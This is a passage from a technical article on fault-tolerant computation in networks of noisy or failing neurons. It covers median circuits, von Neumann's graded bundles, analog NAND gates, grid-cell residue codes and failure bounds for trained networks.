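| 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | y, m |
| 3, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | x, y, m |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | z, m |

When the copies agree, x, y and z should all be 0, so losing their signals does no harm. When a copy is missing, a second fault can make the result wrong, and the wrong value is not always 0. For example, if the copies are 3, 3 and 0 and z fails, the result is 6. A later median discards a 6 as easily as a 0, because only the order of the values matters.

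If each copy is missing 1% of the time and each neuron fails 1% of the time, the median is wrong 1.07% of the time. Nearly all of these errors come from the last neuron, as with a noisy majority gate. But if three separate medians form a new bundle, the bundle's own median is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens at most 0.034% of the time.

### The threshold of 3.72%

To reduce the error further, Zlokapa and colleagues apply the construction to its own output, as in the recursive version of von Neumann's triplicated networks. Each neuron is replaced by nine neurons that compute and three median circuits of four neurons each, wired in the same way as for gates, so every level of protection multiplies the number of neurons by 21.

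They estimated the threshold by simulation. For each level of protection, they gave the neuron random inputs between −1 and 1 and plotted how often its output was wrong against the failure probability p. The protected neuron errs less often than a single unprotected one when p is small, but the additional neurons make it err more often when p is large. The two curves cross at a point called the pseudothreshold. As the number of levels grows, this point shifts less and less and converges on 3.72%. For the half of the inputs that are negative, the correct output is 0, so a missing signal makes no difference. This halves the error at every level and therefore does not move the crossing points.

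The 3.72% figure is therefore a numerical estimate for this construction, assuming independent failures that each remove a neuron's whole output. A revised version of *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives 2.36% for the same recursion with NAND gates that flip their outputs. Formulas of NAND gates can tolerate up to 8.856%, so the recursion falls far short of the best possible construction for gates, and there may well be a better one for neurons too.

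The median is more fragile if individual connections fail instead of whole neurons. It has 13 connections, and losing any one of five of them makes the output wrong even when all three copies agree. For example, if the last neuron loses only its signal from c, it outputs a + b, which is twice the correct value. If each connection fails independently with probability p, the median of three correct copies is wrong with a probability of about 5p, compared with p when only whole outputs vanish. The 3.72% therefore does not apply to connection failures.

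### Why averaging is expensive

A median corrects for missing signals because the remaining copies are exactly right. When every copy carries analog noise of standard deviation σ, even a perfect median of three copies reduces the noise only to 0.67σ. An average does slightly better, at 0.58σ.

The median network also adds its own noise. Even if its three inputs are perfect, the noise from y, z and m adds up to √3 · σ, or 1.73σ, in the output, which is more than the noise of a single neuron.

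More generally, averaging M independent copies reduces the noise to σ/√M. To get the remaining noise down to a target precision τ, we need

M = (σ/τ)²

copies. For flipped bits, Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that the error falls as pᴹ, so that an error probability of δ takes about log(1/δ)/log(1/p) copies. With p = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is three copies. This estimate is too low for a majority vote, which fails when only half of the copies are wrong, but the number of copies still grows only with log(1/δ). The table gives the number that a faultless vote needs when each bit is wrong 1% of the time, next to the number that a faultless average needs when σ is 0.1.

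| Target | Copies of a bit | Copies of a continuous value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7 | 10 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 15 | 10²² |

Reducing the error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² requires roughly twice as many copies of a bit, but a trillion times as many copies of a continuous value. The definition of fault-tolerant computation allows the number of copies to grow only as a power of a logarithm, so averaging copies of a continuous value does not meet it.

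However, the target is the probability of a wrong value in the column for bits and the typical size of the error in the column for continuous values. Averaging is a poor way to make a continuous value precise, but it needs far fewer copies if a fixed tolerance is good enough. With σ = 0.1, 96 copies keep the average within 0.05 of the correct value in all but one in a million cases, and the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the allowed probability of a larger error.

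### How the noise builds up

The average in the table is also taken only once. In a network, noisy neurons do the averaging, and each adds new noise to its own output. Suppose that M neurons each average all M outputs of the layer before. The noise in any one neuron has little effect on the next layer, but all the neurons there receive the same average, and any error in that average is common to all of them. Later averaging cannot remove it. Each layer adds another error of σ/√M, so after T layers the total is

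σ · √(T/M).

With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 neurons per layer, the error is 0.001 after one layer, 0.01 after a hundred and 0.1 after ten thousand, which is as large as the noise in a single neuron. To keep the final error constant, the number of neurons per layer must grow in proportion to the depth, whereas a repetition code for bits needs only logarithmic growth.

Models of short-term memory have the same problem. In some of them, a ring of neurons stores a direction as the position of a bump of activity. Every position is equally stable, so nothing pulls the bump back when noise displaces it. *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* describes the resulting drift as a random walk. Adding neurons slows the drift but does not stop it. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* found in simulations that the variance of the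 position grows in proportion to time, and fitted the network's robustness to drift as a linear function of the number of neurons. In *Visual field map size constrains working memory precision*, larger simulated networks also drifted less, although the noise in each unit was the same. The proposed explanation is that only noise along the ring can move the bump, and a larger network has more directions in which noise can point without moving it.

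### Von Neumann's graded bundles

Von Neumann had already found this limit in 1952 for graded bundles, in which the share of active wires represents a continuous quantity between 0 and 1. Such a bundle can carry more information than one that must be almost fully on or off, and makes arithmetic easy. Taking half the wires of one bundle and half of another gives the average of the two quantities. A layer of NAND gates turns ξ and η into 1 − ξη. He stated, without giving the proof, that these operations and constants can approximate every continuous function whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1.

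The difficulty is accuracy. A bundle of N wires can represent a quantity only in steps of 1/N, and each operation raises the noise to the order of 1/√N. This happens even if every gate is perfect, because the number of gates that receive two active wires depends on how the wires happen to pair up. By von Neumann's formula, the output 1 − ξη has a standard deviation of

√(ξ(1 − ξ)η(1 − η)/N).

Von Neumann put the noise at about 1% per operation for a bundle of 20,000 wires. This estimate is rough, since the formula gives at most 0.18%, which occurs when both inputs are one half. But the errors accumulate, and he wrote that after a moderate number of operations the levels are "more likely to resemble a random sampling of numbers than mathematics".

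Faulty gates also add a systematic error. If they flip their outputs 0.5% of the time, the NAND of two half-active bundles averages 0.7475 instead of 0.75. This shift is larger than the random scatter in a bundle of 20,000 wires, and a larger bundle does not reduce it. However, a designer who knows the failure rate can correct for the shift, but not for random scatter. Maass and Orponen give an extreme example of this distinction. To them, noise that moves a neuron's output from x to very near −x seems less harmful than noise that moves it to an arbitrary value in a somewhat wider range around x, even though the first kind usually moves the output much further.

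Von Neumann thought that the nervous system does use analog quantities, but only crudely, with accuracy "a very minor consideration". He estimated that a signal passes through only about ten synapses on its way from the sense organs through the brain to the muscles, which leaves little opportunity for errors to build up. If each step added an independent error of 0.18% and no step amplified earlier errors, the total error after ten steps would be about 0.6%.

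### Many stable levels

For longer computations, von Neumann proposed a restoring step with more than two stable levels and a dividing point between each pair of neighboring levels. For example, with stable levels at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, repeated restoring steps would move 0.53 back to 0.5. He argued that his operations could approximate such a step, but did not design a network for it.

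The quantity is then no longer truly continuous. Restoring can remove noise only because most values are not allowed, and it also removes any difference smaller than half the distance between levels. Tan and colleagues studied signals with several discrete values, which are digital in the same sense. In their work all wrong values are equally likely, whereas noise in a bundle mostly leads to a neighboring level.

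Noise limits the number of levels a bundle can carry, so graded signals use wires efficiently only at low precision. With noise of 0.18%, a bundle of 20,000 wires has room for about 48 levels, or between five and six bits, if the dividing points are six standard deviations from the levels. Doubling the number of levels requires half the noise and therefore four times as many wires. Ten additional bits would require about a million times as many wires in a single graded bundle, but only ten more bundles if each bundle carried one binary digit.

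In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar drew a similar conclusion for electronics and neurobiology. He proposed that the most efficient computation mixes analog and digital methods and spreads information over many wires, each with an optimal signal-to-noise ratio. He thought the brain probably works this way and that this helps explain how it runs on 12 watts.

*Neural Networks Built from Unreliable Components* (2013) applies digital restoration to associative memories, which recall a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. The neurons have internal noise, but comparing their inputs with firing thresholds keeps the noise from building up. Recall is reliable up to a threshold that depends on both the internal noise and the damage to the pattern.

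### Two analog NAND gates

To measure how much rounding helps, Zlokapa and colleagues compared two analog versions of a NAND gate. Both represent a 0 by the signal −1 and a 1 by the signal +1, and both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to their output. The first gate rounds each input to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, and computes an exact NAND before the noise enters. The second uses its inputs as they are and computes

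(1 − x − y − xy)/2.

This gives the right answer when x and y are exactly −1 or +1, and an intermediate value for inputs in between. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is von Neumann's operation 1 − ξη.

Formulas of rounding gates can compute reliably if σ is below 0.741. For gates without rounding, the limit is 0.339.

The first figure follows from the threshold for noisy NAND formulas. A gate that rounds its inputs rounds a signal to the wrong value only if noise greater than 1 pushes the signal across 0, so each noisy output acts like a bit that flips with a fixed probability. This probability is 0.04% at σ = 0.3 and 2.3% at σ = 0.5, and it reaches the threshold of 8.856% at σ = 0.741.

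Without rounding, no signal is ever simply right or wrong. The average output of a formula is still correct at every noise level, because the errors have a mean of zero and the inputs of each gate are independent. What can go wrong is that the spread around this average grows. To follow it, we can rewrite the gate's function as

1 − ½(1 + x)(1 + y).

Let s₀ be the variance of the noise on a wire that carries a 0, and s₁ the variance on a wire that carries a 1. The variance of the output is then:

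| Intended inputs | Variance of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | s₀²/4 + σ² |
| 0 and 1 | s₀ + s₀s₁/4 + σ² |
| 1 and 1 | 2s₁ + s₁²/4 + σ² |

When both inputs should be 0, their small errors are multiplied together and almost vanish. When both should be 1, the errors add up. In Evans and Pippenger's two-layer restoring step, one layer of such gates therefore suppresses the noise and the other amplifies it. As long as σ is below 0.393, the suppression is strong enough for the noise to settle at a stable level.

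Above σ = 0.393, the noise has no stable level. At σ = 0.45, a signal that starts as a perfect 0 has noise of 1.1 after five restoring steps and more than 7 after ten, while the correct values are only −1 and +1. Noise cannot grow like this in rounding gates, because each gate starts again from exactly −1 or +1. Above their threshold, rounding gates lose the information gradually while their signals stay the same size.

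### Why computing fails before restoring

Between 0.339 and 0.393, gates without rounding can preserve a bit but cannot compute with it. The difficulty arises when one input should be 0 and the other 1. If y is exactly 1, the formula reduces to −x, so the gate passes on all the noise in x and adds its own. Restoring a bit never involves this case, since all copies of the bit should have the same value.

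The output should be a 1, and restoring steps can repair it only if its noise is below a certain limit. The table compares the output's noise, given as a standard deviation, with that limit.

| Gate noise σ | Noise on a restored 0 | Noise after a NAND of 0 and 1 | Limit for restoring a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.339 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

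At σ = 0.30, the NAND leaves the signal well within the limit. At σ = 0.36, the NAND pushes it over the limit, and further restoring steps increase the noise. For ordinary noisy NAND gates, the limits for restoring and computing are both 8.856%.

This difference also affects how much deeper formulas must be near the limit. Zlokapa and colleagues roughly estimate that formulas without rounding become deeper by a factor on the order of (1/Δ) · log(1/Δ), the same form as Evans and Pippenger's estimate. Here Δ is now the difference between the squared limit and σ². The variances above suggest a smaller factor, on the order of log(1/Δ). At σ = 0.339, restoring itself still works well, and each step multiplies a small distance from the limit in the last column by about 1.6. For ordinary NAND gates near their threshold, the corresponding factor is close to 1.

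Zlokapa and colleagues regard the two gates as extremes and argue that other reasonable analog NAND gates would have limits in between. They also stress that the figures are not thresholds for neural networks, because they depend on signals of −1 and +1, and a ReLU network could tolerate more noise by using larger signals.

ReLU neurons can also do the rounding. The difference

ReLU(10s + ½) − ReLU(10s − ½)

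is 0 whenever s is below −0.05 and 1 whenever s is above 0.05. The two neurons still add noise of their own, √2 · σ in total, but any noise in s that leaves it outside this narrow range disappears. So does everything else about s except its sign, which means that a single rounded signal carries only one bit. To represent a finer value, the network has to spread it over several signals, as the brain's grid code does.

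## Neurons protected by the brain's grid code

### Grid cells

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across its surroundings. Hafting and colleagues reported such cells in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have the same lattice shifted by different amounts, so some of them are active wherever the animal is. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a rodent has only a handful of modules, each with thousands of cells.

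Dorrell and Whittington find strong evidence that grid cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. For example, removing a particular receptor disrupted animals' grid cells but not their other spatial cells, and the animals got worse at tasks that require path integration.

Several modules with different periods can together specify an animal's location. A single module is not enough, because the same cells fire again after every period of the lattice.

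### Positions as remainders

Suppose a straight track is divided into numbered positions, and three modules repeat every 3, 5 and 7 positions. Position 8 has the remainders 2, 3 and 1, and position 9 has 0, 4 and 2. Because 3, 5 and 7 have no common factors, no two positions below 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 share all three remainders. With one cell per remainder, 15 cells can distinguish 105 positions. A fourth module with a period of 11 would add 11 cells and extend the range to 1,155 positions.

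Addition is easy in this code because the remainders for each period are added separately, with nothing to carry over. For example, doubling the remainders of 8 gives 4, 6 and 2, and subtracting whole periods leaves 1, 1 and 2, the remainders of 16. This suits path integration, since a movement shifts each module by a fixed amount regardless of the other modules' states.

The code can correct errors if the animal uses only part of the available range. Say that the position must lie between 0 and 14, and that the last remainder of position 8 changes from 1 to 2. No position in this range has the remainders 2, 3 and 2, so the decoder looks for the best match. For each candidate position and each period, it expresses the mismatch as a fraction of a full cycle and takes the cosine of that angle. A perfect match gives 1 and a mismatch of half a cycle gives −1. The candidate with the largest sum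 wins:

| Candidate | Its remainders | Cosines | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 0.62 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 0.31, 1 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 3 | −0.5, 1, 0.62 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 0, 4, 2 | −0.5, 0.31, 1 | 0.81 |

If all three remainders move together, as they do between positions 8 and 9, the result is a valid code for a neighboring position, so the decoder cannot detect the error. But the estimate is only one step off.

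### How well the code corrects errors

In 2011, Sreenivasan and Fiete compared the grid code with an ordinary population code, in which each neuron fires around a single position. For the same number of coding neurons, the ratio of the grid code's error to the ordinary code's falls exponentially as the number of periods grows. A module's error is some fraction of its own short period, whereas the ordinary code's error is some fraction of the whole range. The range that the periods can cover together grows exponentially with their number, so the ordinary code's error becomes far larger than the module's.

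Sreenivasan and Fiete also simulated a simple network that makes the corrections. Each readout cell represents one position and adds up signals from the grid cells. The most active readout cell resets every module to the phases of its position. With 12 modules, periods of 30 to 74 centimeters and a range of 300 meters, the grid code's median error after a walk of nine meters was 34 centimeters. The ordinary code was off by about 78 meters. The grid code reached this accuracy with 5% of the connections deleted and the rest randomly changed by about 2%, and perfect connections barely reduced the error.

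The grid code's exponential advantage holds only if the readout cells aren't counted. Each position needs its own readout cell, so the number of cells grows with the range. If the ordinary code gets the same number of additional neurons, the grid code's advantage stops growing. With realistic numbers for a rat, the grid code's error is then about 40 to 50 times smaller than the ordinary code's, instead of about 100 times smaller. Sreenivasan and Fiete argue that the ordinary code needs a readout network too, because the readout can also use knowledge about where the animal is likely to be.

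The small number of modules in a real brain is a more serious limitation. In a simulation of an animal sitting still for 36 seconds in a box three meters wide, nine modules identified the position correctly every time. With five modules, the corrected grid code did worse than the ordinary code. It recovered only when the readout also took into account that the animal could not have moved far since the last estimate.

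In these simulations, noise disturbs the grid cells, but the readout selects the winner without error. The simulations therefore show error correction with a faultless decoder, not fault-tolerant computation. The network also only estimates a position and does not compute anything new from it.

### A neuron that computes in the code

Zlokapa and colleagues use the grid code to build a logical neuron, a network of noisy neurons that together act as one reliable neuron. Its inputs and output are values in the grid code. With M periods, M neurons carry each value, and each of them outputs a phase, which is the remainder divided by the period. The logical neuron works in four steps:

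1. **Add.** For each period, one neuron multiplies the incoming phases by the weights of the logical neuron and adds them up. The weights must be whole numbers, because a phase does not show how many full cycles came before it.
2. **Compare.** For each possible value of the sum, a decoder unit adds up cosines as in the table above. Since cos(u − v) = cos u · cos v + sin u · sin v, this requires only neurons with sine and cosine output functions and a fixed set of weights.
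3. **Choose.** Each decoder unit applies a step function with a suitable cutoff, so that ideally only the unit for the correct value switches on.
4. **Re-encode.** The active unit sends out a new set of phases. These represent not the decoded value x but f(x), where f is the output function that the logical neuron should have.

When the third step picks the right unit, it removes the earlier noise, leaving only the noise of the neurons that produce the output. The fourth step performs the nonlinear part of the computation without extra resources.

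For example, take the periods 3, 5 and 7 again and let the number 0 stand for a logical 0 and the number 8 for a logical 1. To compute NAND, the network adds the phases of its two inputs with weights of 1. The sum can be 0, 8 or 16, so it needs three decoder units:

| Logical inputs | Sum | Unit for 0 | Unit for 8 | Unit for 16 | Number sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.69 | −0.41 | 8 |
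| 0 and 1 | 8 | −0.69 | 3 | −0.69 | 8 |
| 1 and 1 | 16 | −0.41 | −0.69 | 3 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 1.5, the result stays correct even if all three summed phases are off by a tenth of a cycle, because the correct unit still receives at least 2.43 and the others at most 1.31.

Other gates differ only in the last column. AND outputs 0, 0 and 8; OR outputs 0, 8 and 8; and exclusive-or outputs 0, 8 and 0. To imitate a ReLU neuron, the network needs more possible values. It outputs 0 for every value in the lower half of the range and shifts the upper half down to start at 0.

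This code differs slightly from the one the brain appears to use. In grid cells, nearby positions have similar phases. Zlokapa and colleagues allow only certain values and space them much further apart than the longest period, so even neighboring values have unrelated phases. An uncorrected error can then turn a value into any other allowed value, but small errors no longer accumulate.

### How many periods it takes

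Analog noise makes each phase slightly wrong. If the total noise in a phase has standard deviation s, measured in cycles, the average cosine for the correct value falls from 1 to e^(−2π²s²), so the unit for that value receives M times this amount on average. For every other value, positive and negative cosines cancel, leaving a random scatter proportional to √M. The correct unit therefore stands out more clearly as M grows.

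To keep the probability of a wrong choice below δ, the number of periods must be about

M ≈ e^(aσ²) · (1 + 2σ²) · ln(1/δ).

Here σ is the noise of a single neuron. The exponential makes up for the weakened cosines, and the factor 1 + 2σ² accounts for the noise of the sine and cosine neurons. The constant a depends on how much noise collects in a phase:

a = 4π² · (1 + S·m·w²/3),

where S is the number of possible values, m the number of inputs and w the standard deviation of the weights.

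The smallest possible value of a is 4π², which includes only the noise of the neuron that does the adding. With σ = 0.3 and a target error of one in a million, the formula then gives about 570 periods. The correct unit receives about 96, while the others receive values scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 18.

Lowering the target error from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the number of periods needed, so the grid code, unlike averaging, can satisfy the definition of fault-tolerant computation.

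The dependence on noise is much less favorable. For a NAND gate, the phases also carry the noise of both inputs and of the three decoder units behind each input. Zlokapa and colleagues derive a separate formula for this case, and it gives much larger numbers:

| Noise σ | Periods with a = 4π² | Periods for a NAND gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 570 | 240 million |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 20 trillion |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | about 10¹⁹ |

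Neurons with many inputs are even harder to protect. With 100 inputs, ten possible values and weights with a standard deviation of 1, a is about 13,200, so even noise of σ = 0.03 requires about two million periods.

Zlokapa and colleagues checked the general form of the law by simulating a circuit that multiplies a pair of two-bit numbers, built from six AND gates and two exclusive-or gates. The number of neurons needed grew exponentially with σ² and in proportion to the logarithm of the allowed error, as predicted.

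### The theorem

In principle, the logical neuron can tolerate any amount of Gaussian noise if M is large enough. The replicated step neurons described earlier have the same property when the noise is on their pre-activations. But each decoder unit reads a sine and a cosine for every period, so its fan-in is 2M. If longer computations needed more periods, they would also need neurons with more inputs.

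The theorem that Zlokapa and colleagues state excludes this. A network of faulty neurons can compute any Boolean formula of N gates with error probability at most δ under three conditions:

- Each connection into a neuron fails with probability p, which must be below a fixed p₀.
- Each neuron adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its output, and σ must be below a fixed σ₀.
- No neuron has more than a fixed number of inputs.

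p₀ and σ₀ are positive and do not depend on the formula. The network needs on the order of N · logᵇ(N/δ) neurons, with b = 1 in an earlier version of the theorem.

The proof fixes M, so each neural NAND gate still has some probability of failure. It then treats these gates as ordinary noisy gates and protects them with Evans and Pippenger's construction for NAND formulas, which works up to a failure probability of 8.856%. The grid code only has to bring the gates' failure probability below this level for the outer construction to make the computation reliable.

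With 100,000 periods, the formulas for the neural NAND gate give a limit of about σ = 0.22 if no connections fail, and about p = 0.18 if there is no analog noise. The second figure is conservative because the calculation counts some failures twice. A better construction might also tolerate more noise or more failures, so Zlokapa and colleagues present their thresholds only as lower bounds.

The number of neurons is harder to justify than the existence of a threshold. Evans and Pippenger's formulas grow far faster than N · logᵇ(N/δ). That bound comes from recursive majority voting, which for NAND gates works only up to a failure probability of about 2.36%. For neural gates that fail between 2.36% and 8.856% of the time, reliable computation may be possible, but the argument does not show that the network stays that small.

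### Errors in one direction

A missing signal counts as 0, so synaptic failures bias a neural NAND gate towards one output. Evans and Pippenger assumed that errors towards either output are equally likely. Zlokapa and colleagues assert, without proof, that biased errors are "strictly easier to correct" and that 8.856% is therefore a safe limit for their gates too.

This is true if all the gates have the same error rates. Suppose that every gate turns a 0 into a 1 with probability f₀ and a 1 into a 0 with probability f₁. Repeating Evans and Pippenger's calculation shows that formulas can compute reliably as long as

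(1 − f₁)(1 − f₀ − f₁) > 3/4.

When the two error rates are equal, the limit is the familiar 8.856%, and lowering either rate makes the left side larger. The limit rises to 13.4% if the gates only lose 1s, and to 25% if they only produce false 1s.

The claim fails if only some gates are biased, for the same reason that unequal failure rates cause trouble. At 8.8% noise, the NAND of a 0 and a 1 gives a wire that is on 61.0% of the time, just enough for restoring steps to turn it into a clear 1. If the restoring gates instead produce false 1s 8.8% of the time and never lose a 1, they make fewer errors, but their dividing point rises to 63.4%, so they turn the wire into a 0.

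The neural NAND gates all have the same design, but their error rates depend on their inputs. The phases of the number 0 are all 0, so losing one of those signals has no effect, but losing a phase of the number 8 usually does have one. Gates in different parts of a formula may therefore fail at different rates, and nobody has shown that 8.856% is a safe limit for them. The theorem does not depend on this figure, because the older argument for NAND formulas requires only that no gate fails more than 1.187% of the time. That argument still gives a threshold above zero, but it guarantees reliability over a smaller range of noise.

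### Ten periods and 3,000 copies

No brain has 100,000 grid modules, so to get closer to biology, Zlokapa and colleagues simulated a neural NAND gate with only ten periods but 3,000 copies of each phase. Each layer averaged over the copies in the layer before, and a step function at the end restored exact values. The gate's failure probability stayed below 8.856% for noise up to about σ = 1.4 and synaptic failure up to about p = 0.7.

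Zlokapa and colleagues compare these limits with estimates of σ ≈ 0.5 and p ≈ 0.5 for real neurons, based on experiments from the 1990s. In the abstract of the first version, they write only that the threshold has the same order of magnitude as biological noise. In the final version, they write that the noise in biological neurons is below the threshold.

Most of the improvement over the earlier figures comes from the copies. Averaging 3,000 independent copies reduces noise of 0.5 to 0.009, which is low enough that ten periods are more than enough. In their supplement, Zlokapa and colleagues confirm with simulations that the tolerated noise grows in proportion to the square root of the number of copies.

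For a single bit, plain repetition would work even better. Suppose 3,000 neurons each output the same 0 or 1, with noise added, and each neuron in the next layer averages all the copies of two such bits and computes NAND with a step function. If no connections fail, the error rate from the averaged noise reaches 8.856% only when σ is about 14. Repetition therefore tolerates ten times as much noise as the grid code gate, with 3,000 neurons per value instead of 30,000. The grid code is useful for values with many possible levels, for which averaging requires many neurons. Simulating a NAND gate, which has only three possible sums, does not test this advantage.

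The result also depends on the copies being independent. If the noise in any two copies has correlation ρ, averaging cannot reduce the noise below √ρ · σ, however many copies there are. With σ = 0.5, a correlation of only about 0.2% would keep the averaged noise at the highest level the simulated gate can tolerate.

Measured correlations are much higher. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2013), in *Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System*, analyzed recordings from rats running along a track. In 25 pairs of grid cells with the same period and similar phases, the noise correlation averaged 0.24 and reached 0.8 in one pair. Averaging over cells with a correlation of 0.24 would leave noise of at least 0.24, almost ten times the tolerable level. Pairs with the same period but different phases showed practically no correlation.

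These measurements count against treating thousands of similar grid cells as independent copies, but they do not rule out an error-correcting code. Some of the correlation may be an artifact of assigning recorded spikes to the wrong cell. When Mathis and colleagues added correlations like those measured to a model of the grid code, the code became less precise, but its precision still grew exponentially with the number of modules. Their model assumes that noise in different modules is independent and that the decoder is faultless.

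The network's weights also have to match the rate p at which its connections fail, because the network divides each average by 1 − p to make up for missing signals. If the weights are set for p = 0.5 but only 40% of the signals are lost, every phase comes out 20% too large, and a phase of 0.9 becomes 1.08. More copies do not help, because they all have the same error. As with noisy gates, more reliable components can therefore make the result worse.

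The number of connections is also very large. If each layer averages over all the copies in the previous layer, a decoder unit receives 60,000 inputs, from 3,000 copies each of ten sines and ten cosines. This still satisfies the theorem's condition of a fixed fan-in, but noisier neurons would need more copies and therefore more inputs.

Finally, σ = 0.5 may not be the right figure for grid cells. In the model, a single neuron represents a phase by the strength of its output, so variable firing directly changes the phase. In a real module, the phase depends on which cells are active. For a simulated module of 1,024 cells with random spikes, Sreenivasan and Fiete used phase noise of only 0.039 cycles per 0.2-second step.

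### Evidence from the brain

Zlokapa and colleagues' construction shows that a code like the one in grid cells could support fault-tolerant computation. They say that whether the brain computes this way "remains uncertain without experimental verification". The construction also does not establish whether real neurons could carry out the four steps.

The sine and cosine units are less artificial than they look. Grid cells fire periodically as the animal moves, and Sreenivasan and Fiete showed that adding their signals approximates the sum of cosines. Single neurons may also be able to compute complicated functions. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which an artificial network needed five hidden layers to imitate one biological neuron. But such complex units have the same weakness as those in Winograd and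 Cowan's coded nets, because noise probably enters inside them as well as at their outputs.

The weights are a smaller concern. The theorem assumes they are exact, and Zlokapa and colleagues set them by formula. Sreenivasan and Fiete's network learned its connections from noise-free activity and kept working after random damage. But it needed a dense set of readout cells. When they were 50 centimeters apart, the modules drifted out of step before the simulated animal reached the first one, and almost every later estimate was wrong.

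Researchers also disagree about whether the brain treats grid phases as remainders. Mathis and colleagues favor a nested code, in which the module with the longest period gives a rough position and each shorter period refines it, like the digits of a number. They consider remainder codes more vulnerable to noise, but accept that such codes can work with enough neurons or continual error correction. In recordings, each period is about 0.6 to 0.8 times the next longer one, a ratio they consider cautious for a nested code.

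Grid cells' errors grow with time and distance traveled and shrink when the animal meets a wall, according to the abstract of a 2015 study in *Neuron*, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark*. The wall is an outside source of information, so the shrinking is not evidence that the grid code corrects itself. The growth is not evidence against self-correction either, because a grid code cannot detect an error that shifts all the modules by the same distance. A better test would be whether modules that drift apart return to agreement without a landmark.

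Whitehouse and colleagues (July 2026) compare the threshold of Zlokapa and colleagues to those of quantum computers, where redundancy helps only if the physical components are reliable enough. They look for similar patterns in neural circuits, such as signals that indicate an inconsistency without showing the stored value. They draw the analogy only between mathematical structures and support it with simplified simulations rather than new recordings from neurons.

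## Trained networks with failing neurons and faulty hardware

In the constructions so far, a designer chose the weights and redundancy to withstand failures. Most neural networks get their weights from training, and ordinary training doesn't organize neurons into copies or codes. A trained network can still survive some failures because it usually has more neurons than its task requires.

### Crashed and Byzantine neurons

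In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) calculated how many failures a trained network can tolerate without further training. They borrowed two kinds of failure from distributed computing theory. A crashed neuron sends 0, while a Byzantine neuron can send any value.

Their networks consist of layers of sigmoid neurons with outputs between 0 and 1, and the answer is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. Suppose the answer must stay within 0.10 of the correct value on every input, and is never off by more than 0.01 when all neurons work. Failures may then shift the answer by up to 0.09. In a network with one layer, a crash shifts the answer by at most w, the largest weight in the final sum, so the network tolerates up to 0.09/w crashes. If w is 0.02, any four neurons can crash. Five crashes may be too many, since the five neurons with the largest weights might all output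 nearly 1 on an input where the answer is already off by 0.01 in the direction the crashes shift it.

If neurons can send arbitrarily large values, a single Byzantine neuron in the last layer can make any such network fail. A neuron with a weight of 0.02 that sends 1,000 shifts the answer by 20, whatever the others send. A faulty logic gate can't do this, because its output is always 0 or 1. Taking the median of several copies would discard the extreme value, but a value's influence on a sum grows with its size.

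El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that no neuron can send a value larger than C in magnitude, as real synapses have limited capacity. Strictly, their bound should use the largest possible deviation from the correct value instead of C, since a neuron that sends −C instead of 1 is off by C + 1. For crashes, this deviation is 1.

### Why the layer matters

An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the errors it receives by its weights and adds them up. Its output function then multiplies the total by at most K, the steepest slope of the function, which is ¼ for an ordinary sigmoid. If fₗ of the Nₗ neurons in layer l fail, and wₗ is the largest weight on the connections into that layer, the answer shifts by at most

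C · w · Σ fₗ · Π K(Nₘ − fₘ)wₘ,

where the sum runs over all layers l and the product over all layers m after l. The network tolerates the failures if this is less than the permitted shift.

For example, in a network with 50 neurons per layer and weights of at most 0.1 between layers and 0.02 in the final sum, each additional layer can multiply an error by 50 × 0.1 × K. The table shows how many crashes in a single layer this network tolerates if its answer may shift by up to 0.09.

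| Layer with the crashes | Shift per crash, K = ¼ | Crashes tolerated | Shift per crash, K = ½ | Crashes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.020 | 4 | 0.020 | 4 |
| Second to last | 0.025 | 3 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Third to last | 0.031 | 2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Fifth to last | 0.049 | 1 | 0.781 | 0 |

With K below 0.2, errors in this network would shrink from layer to layer, but this would not restore the signals, because the differences between correct signals are subject to the same limit and would shrink too.

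The bound holds for any choice of failing neurons, so it is very conservative. In a network with 4,096 neurons per layer and the other numbers unchanged, the factor per layer is about 100. Ten layers could then multiply an error by 10²⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful for a large modern network.

Adding copies of neurons does not help against a fixed failure rate. If r copies replace each neuron and each copy has 1/r of the original outgoing weight, a crash does 1/r of the damage and the network tolerates about r times as many crashes. But it also has r times as many neurons that can crash, so the share it tolerates stays the same.

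### Random crashes in wide networks

A less cautious calculation assumes that neurons crash at random. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a network that averages n inputs, all equal to 1. If each input drops to 0 with probability p = 0.001, the expected output is 0.999 for any n. The standard deviation is about √(p/n), which is 0.003 for 100 inputs and 0.0003 for 10,000. If the output depended on only one neuron, the standard deviation would stay at 0.03 however many unused neurons the network had.

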